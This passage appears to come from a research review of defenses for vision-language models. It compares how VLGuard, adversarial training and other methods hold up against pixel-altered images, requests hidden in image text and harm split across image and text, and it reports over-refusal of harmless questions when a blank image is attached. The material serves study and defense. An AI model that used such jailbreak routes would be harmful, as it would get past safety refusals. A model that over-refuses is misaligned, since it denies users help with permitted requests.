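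In the last three rows, the altered images worked mostly as any image does, by bypassing the refusals the model learned from text, and VLGuard fixes that weakness. On these four models, no pixel attack beat a blank image by more than nine points, and on MiniGPT-4 they all did worse. Weng's team had also crafted the VisualAdv images on a different model, which weakens them. VLGuard's apparent resistance to altered pixels in these rows therefore doesn't contradict what Zong and colleagues found at 16/255, because the test provides very little evidence about an attacker who optimizes an image against the tuned model.

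The averages in MMJ-Bench can also mislead, because they do not all cover the same models. On HADES, VLGuard and the stronger version of AdaShield look nearly tied, at 2.9% and 2.8%, but AdaShield's average includes two models that were not trained with VLGuard. On the four models they share, AdaShield averages 1.2% on HADES, and it also leads on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

OmniSafeBench-MM, from December 2025, is the broader successor, with 13 attacks and 15 defenses. VLGuard is again the only training-phase defense. Jia and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5 against four attacks, two of which barely worked on the model even without VLGuard. MML, which scrambles a request inside the image and asks the model to decode it, succeeded 56.6% of the time on GPT-4o but 0.67% on LLaVA-1.5, presumably because LLaVA can't decode the request. A defense can't show any benefit against an attack that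 already fails almost every time. On HIMRD, which divides the harmful intent between image and text, VLGuard cut the success rate from 20.2% to 1.2%.

They interpret a slight rise on MML after VLGuard training as a sign that fine-tuning can open new weaknesses. The rise is half a point in their table and 0.8 points in their text, so it deserves little weight. They also tested 13 of the other defenses on GPT-4o instead of LLaVA, so even this benchmark can't be used to rank VLGuard against most inference-phase methods.

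*MMJailBench*, from August 2026, tests the most recent models of the three but no defenses. It combines 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording them, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, for 16,320 tests per model. Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% on GPT-5 to 78.4% on GLM-4.6V. The wording caused more variation than anything else, which makes it harder to compare papers that use different prompt templates.

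### Irrelevant properties of the image

In their September 2026 study of image attachments, Zhang and colleagues also compared different images, all unrelated to the request. They sent each model the same 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding questions under four conditions. The table shows the share of questions refused.

| Sent with the question | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
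|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 13% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| Blank image | 43% | 14% | 64% | 34% |
| Line drawing | 44% | 25% | 58% | 63% |
| Blank image and an instruction to ignore it | 36% | 47% | 52% | 28% |

Switching from a blank canvas to a line drawing nearly doubled the refusals of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini. Telling the model to ignore the image barely reduced refusals, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it increased them. Saying that an image was attached when none was also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals.

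The size of the image also matters. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the questions as plain text, 73% with a small blank image (256 pixels square) and 86% with a large one (1,536 pixels square). A larger image gives the model a longer input, so the team tested whether length alone raised refusals by padding the text to the same length with neutral filler. Refusals stayed at or below 54%. The team also ran another open model, Gemma 3 12B, both through a commercial host and on its own machines, with nearly the same results, so a hidden filter at the host can't be the cause.

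The study used no natural photographs, and its effect did not appear in some open models. Still, over-refusal rates from two papers can't be compared if the papers used different images, and a before-and-after test is reliable only if both runs use the same image files at the same size.

### Refusals that belong to something else

A month earlier, much the same team had looked at guardrails, separate models that screen requests before the LVLM sees them. When a guardrail blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the LVLM never answers. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used that message to count the two kinds of refusal separately:

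guardrail's share = its blocks / (its blocks + the model's own refusals).

One study tested a text-only guardrail in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. When the harmful request was in the image, the guardrail blocked nothing, and every refusal came from the model. When the request was disguised in text, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 of 100 requests and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. That share rose to 99% when the evaluators gave the guardrail the undisguised request. No guardrail in actual use receives the undisguised request, but the evaluators found that the reference code for such tests supplies it by default.

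Training-phase papers often include ECSO, a defense added when a model is in use, as a baseline, so the way ECSO is tested affects their comparisons. In one test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO's apparent benefit shrank from 63 points to 3 once it received only what the attacker had sent.

After a training-phase defense, the wording of a model's refusals doesn't show which ones the defense added, because they all come from the same network. The only way to tell is to compare them with the original model's answers to the same requests. If the original model already refused most of the test requests, a low attack success rate after training can't be credited to the defense.

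### Pointing instead of answering

All the comparisons so far assume the model replies in words. Many newer LVLMs can also return a point or a box on the image, which a robot or a program that operates a computer can then act on. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, contains 15,401 harmful requests in two matched forms, one asking for an answer and one for a location. In one example, the model has to say or mark which area of a room someone could use to inject drugs unnoticed.

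The average refusal rate across five models fell from 62.9% to 19.4% on direct harm, from 75.9% to 16.7% on questions inviting social stereotypes, and from 43.8% to 12.7% on physical danger around robots. It fell in every model and every category. The true drop may be larger, because an empty box or a box around an obviously irrelevant object counted as a refusal, and some of those were probably mistakes.

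The researchers then fine-tuned the language model inside Qwen3-VL-8B on at most a few hundred refusals, mixed with harmless requests and ordinary pointing tasks. They also trained versions with safety examples in only one form. The table shows refusal rates, with over-refusal in the last row.

| Test | Original | Both forms | Text answers only | Pointing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, asked in text | 78.0% | 92.9% | 86.5% | 95.6% |
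| Direct harm, asked to point | 9.7% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 94.2% |
| Robot danger, asked in text | 45.7% | 79.9% | 63.4% | 84.8% |
| Robot danger, asked to point | 4.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% | 71.3% |
| Harmless MOSSBench requests | 15.3% | 24.7% | 27.3% | 55.0% |

Refusals learned from pointing carried over to text, but not the reverse. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the text-only version had 20 refusals and the pointing version had 100, though 20 were enough to improve the text-only version's text answers. The rise from 4.9% to 68.9% on robot danger is the most impressive result here because the training data didn't cover it. The side effects were moderate. Over-refusal rose by about nine points, but the model located ordinary objects as well as before. Without the harmless examples, the model refused every harmless pointing request in the stereotype test.

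Nearly every defense compared earlier trains only on text answers. No known study tests VLGuard, SPA-VL or the unlearning methods on pointing, but the text-only column suggests they would do badly.

The paper also shows how differences in setup make results hard to compare between studies. It calls its 24.7% over-refusal rate modest next to the 95% that Rong and colleagues found after VLGuard training, but they used a different judge and the "Thinking" version of the model, which had a rate of 21.0% before training instead of 15.3%.

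### What each family has faced

The grid below lists, for each family, a study that ran the test and the most recent model known to have been tested this way. An adaptive attack is one designed against the defended model instead of the original. A filled cell means only that someone ran the test, and a dash means there is no known result.

| Test | Curated examples | Unlearning | Preference optimization and reinforcement learning | Adversarial training | Added modules and closer alignment |
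|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | Weng and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6 | Chakraborty and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Only combined with adversarial training | Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with new encoders | – |
| Words in the image | Rong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Balaji and colleagues, three models including LLaVA | Rong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Hossain and Imteaj, LLaVA, HADES only | Chen, Li and colleagues, LLaVA models |
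| Harm split between image and text | Rong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Chakraborty and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5, one attack | Rong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | – | Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL |
| Poisoned training data | Wang, Che and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | – | Wang, Che and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | – | – |
| Over-refusal | Rong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Chen, Yao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Rong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | – | Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL |
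| General ability | Rong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Chen, Yao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with new encoders | Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL |
| Adaptive attack | Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | – | Chen, Yao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with new encoders | – |

The row for poisoned data has the fewest filled cells. Its two results come from a single experiment on a model trained with both kinds of data, and that experiment used no hidden trigger. It is unknown whether any of the five families makes a model harder to backdoor. A row for persistence after ordinary fine-tuning would also be sparse.

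No known study reports how adversarial training affects over-refusal, or how well it handles harmful requests split between image and text. Both gaps would be easy to fill, since FARE's weights are public and the test sets exist. Added modules have not been put through a strong test with altered pixels, and neither they nor unlearning have been tested against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

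The adaptive row worries me most because all three of its filled cells are based on LLaVA models.

 The Qwen3-VL results look strong, but they come from fixed test sets that no one had tuned to defeat the finished model.

### What developers disclose

Makers of commercial models say little about how they train for safety with images. The short vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with forbidden requests that combine text and images. It reports that the model generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a statistically insignificant drop on hate, but does not describe the training behind these results.

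Elsewhere the card says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason and to follow OpenAI's policies. It also names adversarial training, in which the model learns to resist malicious instructions supplied by an automated attacker. This is broadly the same idea as the nested training used for robust encoders, but OpenAI describes it as a defense against prompt injection (instructions hidden in content the model reads), not against altered pixels.

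Some of OpenAI's testing is better than the academic norm. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the product's filters, which avoids the guardrail problem. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker that supplied no training data, and in its multi-turn tests the attackers adjust to the model's answers. But the descriptions of these jailbreak tests don't mention images.

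Anthropic (2026) summarizes its models on its Transparency Hub. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all accept images. In the training descriptions for Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic says only that the model went through substantial post-training to make it a helpful assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution. The description for Opus is no more specific about images.

Neither VLGuard, SPA-VL, FARE nor any other method compared here appears in these training descriptions. A developer could be using something similar under another name, or a private dataset built the same way, but no current commercial model is confirmed to use any of the compared methods.
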